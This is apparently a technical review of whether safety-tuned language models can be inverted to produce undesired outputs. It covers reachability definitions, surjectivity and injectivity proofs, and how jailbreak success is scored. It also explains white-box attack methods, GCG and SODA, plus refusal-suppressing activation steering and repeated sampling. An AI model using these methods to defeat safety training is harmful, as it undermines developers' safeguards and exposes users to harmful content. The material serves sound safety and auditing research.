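# Whether safety-tuned language models can still be made to produce undesired outputs by white-box inversion, and how alignment changes the search effort

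## What does it mean to invert a language model, and when is an output reachable?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes what text is likely to come next. Inverting the model means choosing an output first, then looking for an input that makes the model produce it. Developers do this to audit models, and attackers do it to get around safety training, the extra training that teaches a model to refuse requests its developer does not want it to fulfil. Safety training might make an output unreachable, or it might only make the inputs that produce it harder to find. Which is true depends a good deal on what "reachable" means, and researchers define it in several ways.

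### From text to next-token probabilities

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model still used in many inversion experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 has one of 151,936. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model turns these tokens into a prediction. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. A matrix turns that list into an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). The network's layers then transform the embeddings, producing intermediate results called activations. Finally, the model outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

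The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, and τ is a setting called the temperature, then

p(i) = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the most likely tokens. Greedy decoding, the limit of zero temperature, always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt always gives the same reply. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so the reply can vary. With either method, the model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole output y after a prompt x is therefore the product of the probabilities of each token of y, given x and the tokens of y before it.

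### Safety training and access

A model trained only on internet text continues whatever text it receives, including harmful text. Developers then train it further using people's preferences between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the kinds of replies people preferred, and in direct preference optimisation, they train on the preferences without a separate reward model. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far users can control generative models, names both as standard ways to align a model's behaviour. The visible result is the refusal, a reply in which the model declines, often opening with an apology.

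This training changes the model's weights and therefore its token probabilities. After an unwanted request, tokens that begin a refusal become more likely and tokens that begin an answer become less likely. But the vocabulary stays the same, and softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

A searcher with white-box access can read the model's weights, activations and gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the probability of the chosen output. A searcher with black-box access can only send text and read replies. There are also intermediate levels of access. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) considers services that return the full list of next-token probabilities, only the top few, or only text.

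### Weak and exact inversion

Denamganaï and Subr (2026), in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, define inversion as a minimisation. Write f(p) for the model's output on prompt p, y for the target, and d for some measure of the distance between two outputs. Inversion looks for

x = argmin d(f(p), y), over all prompts p of N tokens

Because there are finitely many prompts to choose from, at least one has the smallest distance to the target output. The target is reachable if that distance is zero. For greedy decoding, Skapars and colleagues calculate the distance by subtracting the probability of the target's token from that of the model's most likely token at each position, then adding up the differences. Suppose the target is "The cat sat", with one token per word, and for some prompt the three words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, while the most likely tokens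 have 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. The distance is 0.1, and greedy decoding departs from the target at the second word. If the distance were zero, greedy decoding would produce the whole sentence, barring ties. Other definitions are looser. For example, *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) accepts any prompt whose response is similar to the target within a set tolerance.

Recovering the prompt that somebody originally typed is a separate task, which none of these definitions requires. *Was it Slander?* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exact inversion, which recovers the original prompt, from weak inversion, which finds any prompt that makes the output at least as probable as the original did. Its motivating case is a user who publishes an offensive output but keeps the prompt secret, leaving the developer to work out whether the model produced it.

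In its best configuration, the search achieved weak inversion for 99% of the test outputs and exact inversion for none. Letting it run for 2,400 minutes produced more weak inversions but still no exact ones. The best configuration, however, started from a copy of the target text, and 86% of the outputs already met the weak criterion before any searching. From random starting points, the share meeting it rose only from 13% to 31%. The criterion is also relative to the secret prompt, so if that prompt gave the output a tiny probability, a candidate that gives it an equally tiny probability passes. The search evolved its candidates by mutation, without gradients, so a white-box search might well do better.

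Exact inversion is hard mostly because text contains little information about the prompt that produced it. Morris and colleagues trained a second model to guess hidden prompts. It recovered 23% of them word for word from the next-token probabilities of Llama-2 Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, but none from sampled text. In 2025, Skapars and colleagues recovered about 17% of random prompts of at most three tokens from 100 tokens of output text, and 99.9% from the complete logits for a single output token. Exact inversion is much easier with access to the internal activations. The algorithm in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) used them to recover every 20-token prompt it was tested on with GPT-2 Small.

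Only weak inversion matters for the question of undesired outputs. An output is reachable if at least one permitted input produces it, whether or not anyone has ever typed that input. An output that nobody has yet obtained has no original prompt to recover. Denamganaï and Subr object to scoring inversion by recovery of the original prompt for a related reason, since that method counts different prompts that work just as well as failures. Such prompts are common, and they can look very odd. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) searched for ten-token prompts that would elicit the answer to each of 371 harmless trivia questions. A plain gradient-guided search tended to find unreadable strings that made the answer more likely than the real question did.

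### What the searcher may put in

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrow the idea of a reachable set from control theory. For a given starting text and maximum prompt length k, the reachable set contains every output that some prompt of at most k tokens produces under greedy decoding. They exclude the trivial case of writing the target directly into the model's reply. With starting texts from Wikipedia and k = 10, they could make the model produce the true next token at least 97% of the time, and any of its 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. These results are only a baseline, because they cover single tokens from models without safety training.

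Under sampling, this definition makes every string reachable from any prompt unless it includes a threshold, because every token has some probability. A string of ten tokens with a probability of 1% each would count as reachable, even though its chance of being sampled is one in 10^20. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, therefore count an output as reachable only if its probability is at least a chosen threshold θ.

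A search must specify the kind of input allowed as well as its length. Usually the input is text, a sequence of tokens that a user could in principle type. With white-box access, the searcher can instead feed the network arbitrary vectors, called soft inputs. For example, one position might hold a blend of 70% "tea" and 30% "coffee", which no one could type. Soft inputs include the embeddings of every text prompt, along with vectors that match no text. A soft input that yields the target therefore shows only that the network's later layers can produce it. To get a text prompt, the searcher still has to convert the vectors to tokens, which may change the output.

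The third option is to leave the prompt alone and edit the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed vector at every position, a technique called steering. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under fairly mild assumptions that, almost surely, no text prompt produces the same internal state as steering does. Prompts are countable, so they can reach only countably many states in a continuous space, and steering moves the model to a state outside that set. They warn against treating a successful edit as evidence that a prompt could do the same. The warning is sound, but the proof covers only exact equality of internal states, and many different states lead to the same next token. The theorem therefore does not settle whether some prompt could produce an output that was obtained by steering.

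### What counts as reaching the output

Suppose a developer has trained a model never to explain how to make lemonade. A searcher might want an exact sentence, such as "Mix lemon juice, sugar and cold water." They might accept a reply that opens with agreement, expecting a model that starts helpfully to continue that way. Or they might ask a judge, either a person or another model, whether the whole reply explains how to make lemonade. (With harmful requests, the judge decides whether the reply is harmful.) Here is how three possible replies fare under each test.

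| Reply | Sentence appears word for word | Opens with agreement | Judge finds instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is how to make lemonade! Lemons are yellow and grow on trees." | No | Yes | No |
| "Squeeze four lemons, stir in sugar and top up with water." | No | No | Yes |
| "You wrote: Mix lemon juice, sugar and cold water." | Yes | No | No, if echoes do not count |

If a search can get nothing better than the first reply, a researcher who checks how replies begin will count the forbidden output as reachable, while one who uses a judge will not. The third reply resembles what happened in a 2024 study by Skapars and colleagues. The most successful searches in that study began with the target inside the prompt, and their final prompts still contained most of it. The authors suspect that the added text led the model to repeat what it had received.

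*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) treats searching for a specific string and searching for behaviour that fits a written description as two versions of one problem. The two versions can give very different success rates. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early studies of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety training) often counted any reply that did not begin with a stock refusal phrase as a success. This criterion is even weaker than requiring the model to agree to the request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three open models and scored the replies in several ways. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time when a judge model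 read the replies. On one of the models, 31 of 50 replies only translated the request back into English.

Judges make mistakes too. Mu compared six automated judges with human labels. On a set of replies that contained no outright refusals, about a third of the replies that one widely used judge counted as successes were labeled failures by humans. Judges also apply different standards. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range from non-refusal, which breaks the developer's policy even if the content is wrong, to content that is correct, complete and usable. A study of what safety training prevents might reasonably use either end of this range, as long as it reports which one it used.

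### Counting the effort

An output is reachable if at least one prompt produces it, however hard that prompt is to find. GPT-2 has 50,257^10, or about 10^47, possible ten-token prompts, and a machine testing a billion of them per second would need about 10^30 years to try them all. If exactly one of those prompts produces a forbidden sentence, the sentence is still reachable. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) study whether every output has some input that produces it, and they caution that the existence of an input does not guarantee that anyone can find it with feasible computation. A claim about risk therefore needs to specify how much computation is available for the search.

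Researchers measure search effort in several units. A search step is one update of the candidate input. A repetition is a fresh try, such as a restart, another sample or a reworded prompt. A query is one call to the model, and FLOPs (floating-point operations) count the arithmetic. These units are hard to convert into one another. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, one gradient-based attack used 250 steps with 512 candidates each, or 128,000 candidates, but collected only one reply per request, so it counts as one attempt when effort is measured in replies. The time per step also varies with the model. A thousand steps of the 2025 search by Skapars and colleagues took about 12 seconds on a model with 33 million parameters and 30 seconds on one with 85 million.

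If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, ninety tries give about a 60% chance. The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from a run of failures. Cheng and colleagues derive how many random inputs a tester must try before concluding, with a given confidence, that every kind of outcome with probability of at least p has appeared. With two kinds of outcome (the model refuses or it complies) and 95% confidence, their formula gives 368 trials at p = 1% and about 36,900 at p = 0.01%. Even then, the tester has ruled out only outcomes at least that common among the inputs they drew from, and would almost certainly miss a lone strange string that works.

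Nguyen and colleagues also tested plain repetition on Llama 2, using 50 harmful requests and no attack. When they sent each request once, the judge model counted none of the replies as a success. When they sent each request 100 times in the same words, it counted at least one reply as a success for half of the requests. That 50% may be too high, because some of the replies were incoherent and the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake.

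## Does every output have an input that produces it?

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. If language models were always surjective, no amount of safety training could make an output impossible to produce. In 2025, Jiang and Haghtalab proved that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, are surjective when both their inputs and their outputs are vectors. But for text, whether a model is surjective depends on the lengths of the prompt and the output.

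### The fixed-point proof

A transformer carries one vector for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which mixes information between positions, and a small network that works on each position separately. GPT-style models treat both parts in the same way. They normalise the incoming vector x, feed it to the part, and add the result back to x. If f stands for the part, the output is

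g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

LN (layer normalisation) subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, rescales the vector to a fixed length, and then stretches and shifts it by learned constants. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that g is surjective for any continuous function f, meaning that every target vector y has an input that produces it. The argument has four steps.

1. Rescaling gives every vector the same length, √d for a vector with d entries. The stretch and the shift are fixed as well, so LN(x) always lies inside a ball of fixed size, however large x is.
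2. A continuous function cannot grow without limit on such a ball. There is therefore a number M that the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds.
3. Define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). Its length is at most ‖y‖ + M, where ‖y‖ is the length of y. So F sends every point of the ball with radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 to a point in that same ball.
4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a classic result in topology, a continuous function from a ball to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Call that point x*. Then x* = y − f(LN(x*)), which rearranges to x* + f(LN(x*)) = y. So x* is an input that produces y.

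Suppose inputs and outputs are single numbers, with g(x) = x + f(x) and f(x) always between −3 and 3. If the target is 10, the input 7 gives at most 10 and the input 13 gives at least 10. Since g is continuous, some input between 7 and 13 gives exactly 10. The same argument works for any target because f can shift the output by only a limited amount.

The same argument works for whole sequences of vectors. A chain of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends from one part to a layer and then to the full stack. The argument fails without the step that adds x back. Jiang and Haghtalab show that, for a sizeable share of possible weights, attention on its own and simple two-layer networks each leave some outputs unreachable. For example, a network that adds up non-negative numbers with positive weights can't produce a value below a fixed minimum.

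The proof assumes nothing about the weights except that f is continuous, so it applies equally before and after safety training. For the same reason, it reveals little about any particular model. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is also surjective, though it has no knowledge or skills.

The model computes the logit of each token i as the product b·h_i, where b is the model's final vector and h_i is a stored vector for that token. If h_i has a larger product with itself than with any other token's vector, setting b to a large multiple of h_i pushes the probability of token i towards 1. Surjectivity guarantees that some input gives this b. Greedy decoding will then choose token i, which is a much stronger result than softmax giving every token some probability. Without the condition on h_i, greedy decoding might never choose the token.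 For example, if a token's vector lay exactly halfway between those of two other tokens, its logit would always be the average of theirs and could never exceed both.

### The GPT-2 test

The fixed-point theorem guarantees that an input exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore searched for inputs to GPT-2 by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a vector in the direction that reduces an error. They used 45 targets. Twenty were sentences of 7 to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, years after GPT-2 was trained. The other 25 were strings of 2 to 50 random vocabulary items.

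The search worked through each sentence from left to right. At each position, it started from a vector of zeros and took 200 steps to bring the final-layer vector close to the target token's, then fixed that input and moved to the next position. It succeeded on all 45 sentences, taking about ten seconds per token on one A100 graphics processor.

GPT-2 has no safety training, so the test could not show whether such training makes the search harder. The test also gave the searcher a free vector at every position of the output, which is far more control than a user has. In ordinary use, the searcher controls only the prompt, and the model then continues from its own earlier output, which GPT-2 never had to do in this test.

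In the test, GPT-2 produced sentences that it could not have seen in training. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that, in questions of copyright, a model's ability to reproduce a sentence is not reliable evidence that the sentence was in its training data, though people sometimes treat it that way. Similarly, extracting a forbidden sentence with freely chosen vectors is weak evidence that the model had learned its content, since the vectors may have supplied it.

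### When the model has to continue from its own output

Jiang and Haghtalab also prove a result in the other direction (Theorem B.3). Suppose a transformer receives n input vectors and produces an output vector b₁, which becomes the next input, and the model then produces b₂. Whatever the weights and however long the prompt, there are some pairs (b₁, b₂) that no input produces.

This is because each part of the network adds only a limited amount to the vector at its position, the same feature that made the first theorem work. The whole stack can therefore move a vector by at most some distance C. Since b₁ is the input at the position that yields b₂, the two outputs can be at most C apart. For example, if b₁ is zero and b₂ is longer than C, no prompt produces that pair.

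One might conclude that some two-token texts are unreachable, but this doesn't follow. Each token corresponds to a whole region of vectors, all those for which it has the highest logit. Doubling or halving a vector leaves the order of the logits unchanged, so every region that contains a vector also contains shorter copies of it, as close to zero as one likes. For any two tokens with such regions, there are therefore vectors b₁ and b₂ less than C apart. The theorem rules out certain pairs of vectors, but it never rules out every pair that would give a particular two-token text. (It doesn't prove that a prompt reaches one of the remaining pairs, either.)

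The theorem's procedure also differs slightly from real text generation. It feeds the raw vector b₁ back into the network, whereas a language model picks a token and feeds in that token's embedding. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their positive theorems do not directly apply to attacks that use text prompts and ordinary generation.

Surjectivity also does not establish how much computation is needed to find the input. Jiang and Haghtalab accept that the search may be intractable in the worst case, but they do not find this very reassuring. An attacker needs to succeed on only some harmful targets, and they take the large number of working jailbreaks as a sign that computation is rarely the obstacle.

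The searcher also has to know the target output. Someone who can already write out a forbidden text in full learns little by making a model repeat it. The danger is greater when the searcher knows only how the reply should begin and the model fills in the rest, or when a transformer controls a robot, because the searcher may know exactly which movement would cause harm. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that safety training alone is not a sufficient defence. For text, successful attacks support that conclusion better than the theorem does.

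### How much a few vectors can carry

The surjectivity theorem assumes one free vector per output token, with entries that can be any real number. With fewer vectors and the rounded numbers a computer uses, most long outputs become unreachable, even for soft inputs. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple upper limit on how many tokens one vector can specify. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, and picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so the limit is about 1,931 tokens.

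They then measured how close real models come to the limit. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained one input vector per text until the model predicted at least 99% of the text's tokens correctly. Llama-3.2-1B, which uses vectors of that size, reached this accuracy on texts of up to 512 tokens. The larger Llama-3.1-8B reached it on 1,568 tokens from a novel, and the same number from fan fiction published after the model's release, but on only 792 tokens of random words. They gave the model the correct earlier tokens at each step, so a few errors would not have disrupted the rest of the text as they could in free generation.

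Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, turned the capacity limit into a theorem. Suppose a model cannot tell apart inputs that differ by less than ε in every entry, and all its vectors have d entries and lie within a radius r. Then m soft input vectors can produce at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different outputs. This is a bound on how many distinguishable inputs fit into the available space. With V tokens in the vocabulary, there are V^n possible outputs of n tokens. Once n passes a threshold proportional to m, some of them must be unreachable, and the reachable share shrinks exponentially with every further token.

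To test this, Meyer and colleagues trained between one and five input vectors for each target text and let the model generate freely, counting only exact matches as successes. Across models with 160 million to 3 billion parameters, the success rate stayed high until the texts reached a certain length, then fell sharply. In the model for which they report the fit, the length at which half the texts succeeded grew almost linearly with the number of vectors. The simplest form of the theory overestimated this growth rate by a factor of about 8 to 20. The overestimate fell to a factor of about 5 to 11 after they accounted for the actual shape of the space that the vectors occupy and for some tokens taking up more of it than others.

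Under a stronger assumption about precision, they also prove that a model can produce only finitely many outputs, however long the prompts are. The threshold in this version is too high to matter in practice for undesired text, since it would exceed 10^200 tokens even if each entry of a 768-number vector could take only two distinguishable values. They support the idea with an experiment in which models trained to copy strings failed abruptly beyond some length. This is weaker evidence than the test with trained vectors, because a model that fails to copy a string from one prompt might still produce it from another.

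A harmful paragraph of a few hundred tokens fits comfortably within the capacity that Kuratov and colleagues measured for a single vector in the larger models. Many different vectors may also produce the same text. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) notes that in the Kuratov study, training from different random starts often led to vectors far apart for the same text. Its own experiments show that a frozen model can accurately produce several tokens in one pass, without reading its earlier output. Limited capacity therefore gives a developer little protection against soft inputs, at least for short texts.

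### Counting text prompts

The limits are much tighter for text, as a simple count shows. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 ten-token prompts and 50,000^20, or about 10^94, twenty-token outputs. Under greedy decoding each prompt produces exactly one output, so ten-token prompts can reach at most about one in 10^47 of the twenty-token outputs. No language model is therefore surjective in this sense, whatever its architecture or training.

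Sampling changes little. If an output counts as reachable only when some prompt gives it a probability of at least 1%, each prompt can reach at most 100 outputs, because probabilities add up to 1. The ten-token prompts then reach at most 10^49 outputs out of 10^94. Meyer and colleagues also note that if no prompt produces a sequence under greedy decoding, no prompt gives it a probability above 50% under sampling. For a sequence to have a probability above 50%, each of its tokens must have a probability above 50% at its position, and greedy decoding would then pick them all.

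However, almost all of the 10^94 outputs are gibberish, and the outputs a developer wants to prevent are fluent. Suppose an output counts as plausible only if each of its tokens is among the model's 21 most likely tokens at that point. From a given starting point, there are 21^20 such outputs of twenty tokens, or about 3 × 10^26. Ten-token prompts outnumber them by more than 10^20 to one. Prompts would still outnumber plausible outputs if each token could be any of the 223 most likely.

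For any fixed prompt length, sufficiently long outputs outnumber the possible prompts. With 21 plausible choices for each output token, there are enough ten-token prompts for every plausible output of up to 35 tokens, but not for every one of 36. Each extra prompt token raises that limit by about three and a half tokens. A searcher who can use several hundred prompt tokens therefore has enough possible prompts for every plausible answer of ordinary length.

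Even if there are enough prompts, they may not produce the outputs of interest, since billions of them might all lead to the same apology. Safety training can also push a forbidden continuation out of the 21 most likely tokens after a direct request. But it can't change the number of available prompts, so the counting argument gives the same limit before and after training. That argument shows that some outputs can't be reached from short prompts, but it doesn't identify them, and there is no reason to expect them to be the ones a developer worries about. Theories that do connect prompt length with alignment, such as Behavior Expectation Bounds, start from the model's probabilities instead.

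### Reachable sets in control theory

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, offers a way to ask about particular outputs. Bhargava and colleagues prove a condition under which no prompt of k tokens can work, though only for a single attention layer. The output of such a layer at each position is a weighted average of contributions from all the tokens it reads. Some of these tokens belong to a fixed text, and k of them belong to the searcher. The target is unreachable if, at any position,

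‖Y⊥‖ > kγ

Here Y⊥ is the part of the layer's output for the fixed text alone that is at right angles to the target. The number γ depends on the weights, the fixed text and the largest vectors the searcher may use. The fixed text can move the output so far from the target's direction that k tokens cannot bring it back. The limit on the right grows with k, so the condition rules out fewer targets for longer prompts. The condition covers one attention layer and exact output vectors, so it cannot prove that a full model will never produce a given sentence. It is consistent with the result of Jiang and Haghtalab, who also find unreachable outputs for attention alone, but not when the layer adds its input back.

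Bhargava and colleagues found that short prompts could nearly always elicit the true next word of a Wikipedia passage. Their most informative experiment instead used target tokens picked evenly from the most likely to the least likely, and prompts of up to ten tokens succeeded for only 46% of them on the model Falcon-7b. A shortage of possible prompts cannot explain the other 54%, because there are vastly more ten-token prompts than single tokens. Either no such prompt exists for those tokens or the search missed it, and the experiment does not show which.

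Among the tokens that the search reached, the required prompt length had little to do with how unlikely the token was initially. Bhargava and colleagues infer that a low probability does not guarantee that an output is unreachable. This matters for safety training, which lowers the probabilities of unwanted tokens, although the experiments did not cover whole sequences or safety-trained models.

Cheng and colleagues (2026) measure a property of the reply, such as its formality on a scale from 0 to 1, and ask which values a user can obtain, rather than which exact words. A value is reachable from a given start of the conversation if some input leads to it. It is controllable if it is reachable from every start, or in their practical version, from nearly every start. Text prompts are countable, so they can reach only countably many exact values, even on a continuous scale. Cheng and colleagues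 call this the discrete bottleneck and get around it by accepting any value within a set margin of the target.

In one experiment, three small chat models were asked for stories with a requested level of formality and corrected over five turns. Without examples in the first request, none of the models covered the whole scale. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it from at least 90% of the starting points, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Larger Qwen models covered more of the scale than smaller ones, but they were not very accurate. The 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for values chosen at random.

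The statistical guarantees on these results cover only the kinds of prompt the researchers sampled. Before running the test, Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input could produce the requested levels of formality. So when a model "failed" to reach part of the scale, a suitable prompt existed but the test had not included it. Similarly, when a safety evaluation samples ordinary requests and finds only refusals, other prompts may still produce the undesired outputs.

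### Different prompts, different internal states

Injectivity is easy to confuse with surjectivity, since both concern running a model backwards. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, and surjective if every possible output has an input that produces it. Suppose a model can answer only "tea", "coffee", "milk" or "water". If there are three prompts and each gets a different answer, the model is injective on those prompts but not surjective, because none of them produces the fourth answer. With five prompts, the model could give all four answers and so be surjective, but two prompts would have to share an answer, so it would not be injective.

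*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that different prompts almost surely leave a transformer in different internal states at the last token. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, in the way that a curve has no area. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore give the prompts different states with probability one, and this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state.

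*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the argument to the model's full list of next-token probabilities, which is also almost surely different for every prompt. Both results treat weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them.

Injectivity is lost once the model chooses a token. There are about 10^47 ten-token prompts but only 50,000 tokens, so many prompts must share the same next token. "The capital of France is" and "France's capital city is" may both lead to "Paris", though they produce different internal states. Injectivity therefore makes it possible to recover a prompt from internal activations, but it doesn't help to decide whether any prompt produces a forbidden sentence, because an injective model could still refuse every request.

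### Internal states that no prompt produces

Injectivity helps explain why activation steering can put a model into states that no prompt can produce. Mishra and colleagues build their 2026 proof on it. They take the squared distance between a steered state and the state that some other prompt produces, which is a real-analytic function of the weights and the steering vector together. When the steering vector is zero, this is the squared distance between the states of two unsteered prompts, which is almost never zero. The function therefore isn't zero everywhere, so a randomly drawn steering vector almost surely leads to a state that no prompt produces.

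Researchers usually compute steering vectors as the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts, such as requests it refuses and requests it answers, rather than drawing them at random. Mishra and colleagues prove the same result for these vectors. They also show that if a vector is built to match another prompt's state at one position, the two states almost surely separate at the next token.

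The researchers then tested three chat models of about a billion parameters or less, using ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. One vector suppressed refusals and the other gave the model a malicious personality. An inversion algorithm recovered the original prompts from normal activations every time, but on steered activations it found no match even for the first token. When the researchers took the closest available token at each position, they mostly recovered the original request. Given that text, the model behaved as it would without steering.

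Prompts can still lead to behaviour similar to that of a steered model, even when the internal states differ. In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues filled a Llama model's prompt with example exchanges. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it had under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples.

A further test by Mishra and colleagues supports their warning that success with steering need not carry over to prompts. They used a Llama-3-8B model that developers had hardened by training it against disturbances to its activations. Steering succeeded on 91% of 572 harmful requests, while a simple attack without access to the activations succeeded on none. They scored both crudely, by looking for certain phrases in the replies, but the gap is too wide for scoring alone to explain. Since they tried only one simple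 attack, a better text prompt might still work on the same model.

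## How does white-box search find an input for a chosen output?

Even a short prompt has more possible forms than any computer could test, so a search has to choose which changes to try. Gradients can show which changes are promising, but only if the changes are small. Text can't change by small amounts, since no word lies a tenth of the way from "tea" to "coffee". Search methods differ mainly in how they get around this problem.

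### Two places where gradients stop

Denamganaï and Subr identify two points at which a language model blocks gradients. The first is the input, where the model finds the embedding of token number i by reading row i of a table. A slight increase in i is meaningless, since the next row may hold an unrelated word. The second is the output, where the model computes smooth probabilities but then picks a single token. A small change in the probabilities either has no effect on which token it picks or changes it to a different one. An early change can alter everything that follows, because the model takes the chosen token as input when it picks later ones.

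The output problem has a simple remedy when the searcher already knows the target. Instead of letting the model continue from its own choices, the searcher feeds it the target's tokens and reads off the probability of each next one. Researchers call this teacher forcing. The search then minimises a loss that depends smoothly on the embeddings, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write as

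L(x) = −Σ log p(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

where x is the prompt and y the target. Take "The cat sat" again, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 for its three words. The whole sentence has a probability of 0.09, so the loss is 2.4. Once the loss falls below about 0.69, the sentence has a probability above 50%, and greedy decoding must produce it.

### Soft inputs and rounding

The simplest way around the input problem is to skip the table and treat the embeddings as free numbers. Each step moves the vector e a little against the gradient:

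e ← e − γ∇L(e)

The number γ sets the step size. Most of the studies here use Adam, a version of this rule that adjusts the step size using running averages of past gradients. Jiang and Haghtalab searched GPT-2 by gradient descent on free vectors, which works well if the searcher needs only a soft input.

To get text, the searcher has to replace each vector with a real token, and the nearest one may be wrong. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studied this on an easier problem, recovering ten-token prompts from GPT-2's final-layer activations. Because the activations were available at every position, the search could solve for one token at a time. For each token, it optimised a free vector, then tested the nearest real tokens until one reproduced the activation. When it could test up to the 2,000 nearest tokens, it recovered about 14% of prompts after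 250 steps per token and 84% after 2,000 steps.

When the search chose a wrong token, the correct one typically never became the nearest, however long the search ran. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings are close together. With 2,000 steps and a shortlist of 10,000 tokens, the search recovered 97.5% of prompts. An existing method that tries a real token at every step recovered all of them and was 27 to 47 times faster. In this setting, a searcher can use the activations to check each token immediately, but a searcher who has only a target sentence cannot, because the effect of each prompt token depends on the others.

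### GCG: ranking and testing swaps

Zou and colleagues' greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) method always works with real text. It is best known for getting past safety training, but the algorithm is the same for a harmless target.

GCG takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vectors, which gives one number for every vocabulary token at every position. If g holds these numbers for one position, replacing token a with token b there should change the loss by about g_b − g_a. A single gradient calculation therefore estimates the effect of every single-token swap, about half a million for a ten-token prompt to GPT-2.

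These estimates are rough, since a gradient describes tiny changes and a swap is a large one, so GCG uses them only to shortlist swaps. At each step, it lists the most promising replacements for each position, draws some swaps at random from those lists, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and keeps the prompt with the lowest loss. Suppose the estimated drop in loss is 0.9 for putting "kitten" in one position and 0.5 for putting "rug" in another. If the actual drops are 0.1 and 0.3, GCG keeps "rug".

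An earlier method, AutoPrompt, picks one position first and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues found that considering all positions worked much better for the same number of model runs. Those runs use most of the search's compute. When Skapars and colleagues used GCG for inversion, they allowed 700 steps with 700 candidates each, or 490,000 runs per target.

### SODA: blending tokens

Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam (SODA), the 2025 method of Skapars and colleagues, adjusts every position at once. Each position has a list z of scores, one per vocabulary token. The model receives a blend of all the token embeddings, weighted by

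h = softmax(z/τ)

All scores start at zero, so every token has equal weight. The temperature τ is low, usually 0.05, so small differences in score soon give one token most of the weight. After each update, SODA shrinks the scores slightly towards zero, then takes the highest-scoring token at each position and checks whether that text produces the target output. It also clears Adam's running averages at regular intervals and, less often, restarts from random scores.

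Blending alone did not help. The test used 10,000 random prompts of one to ten tokens on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, and the search had access to the full logits for one output token. Blending recovered 23% of the prompts, compared with 25% for free embeddings. Shrinking the scores, clearing the averages and dropping a standard correction from Adam raised blending's recovery rate to 79.5%. With similar computing time, GCG recovered 11.8% and the best competing method recovered 19.7%.

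Longer prompts were harder to recover on every model, as these percentages show:

| Model | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 Small (85M) | 50,257 | 99.3 | 93.7 | 29.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 50,257 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 32.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 93.2 | 67.4 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
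| Qwen-2.5-3B | 151,936 | 93.8 | 42.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

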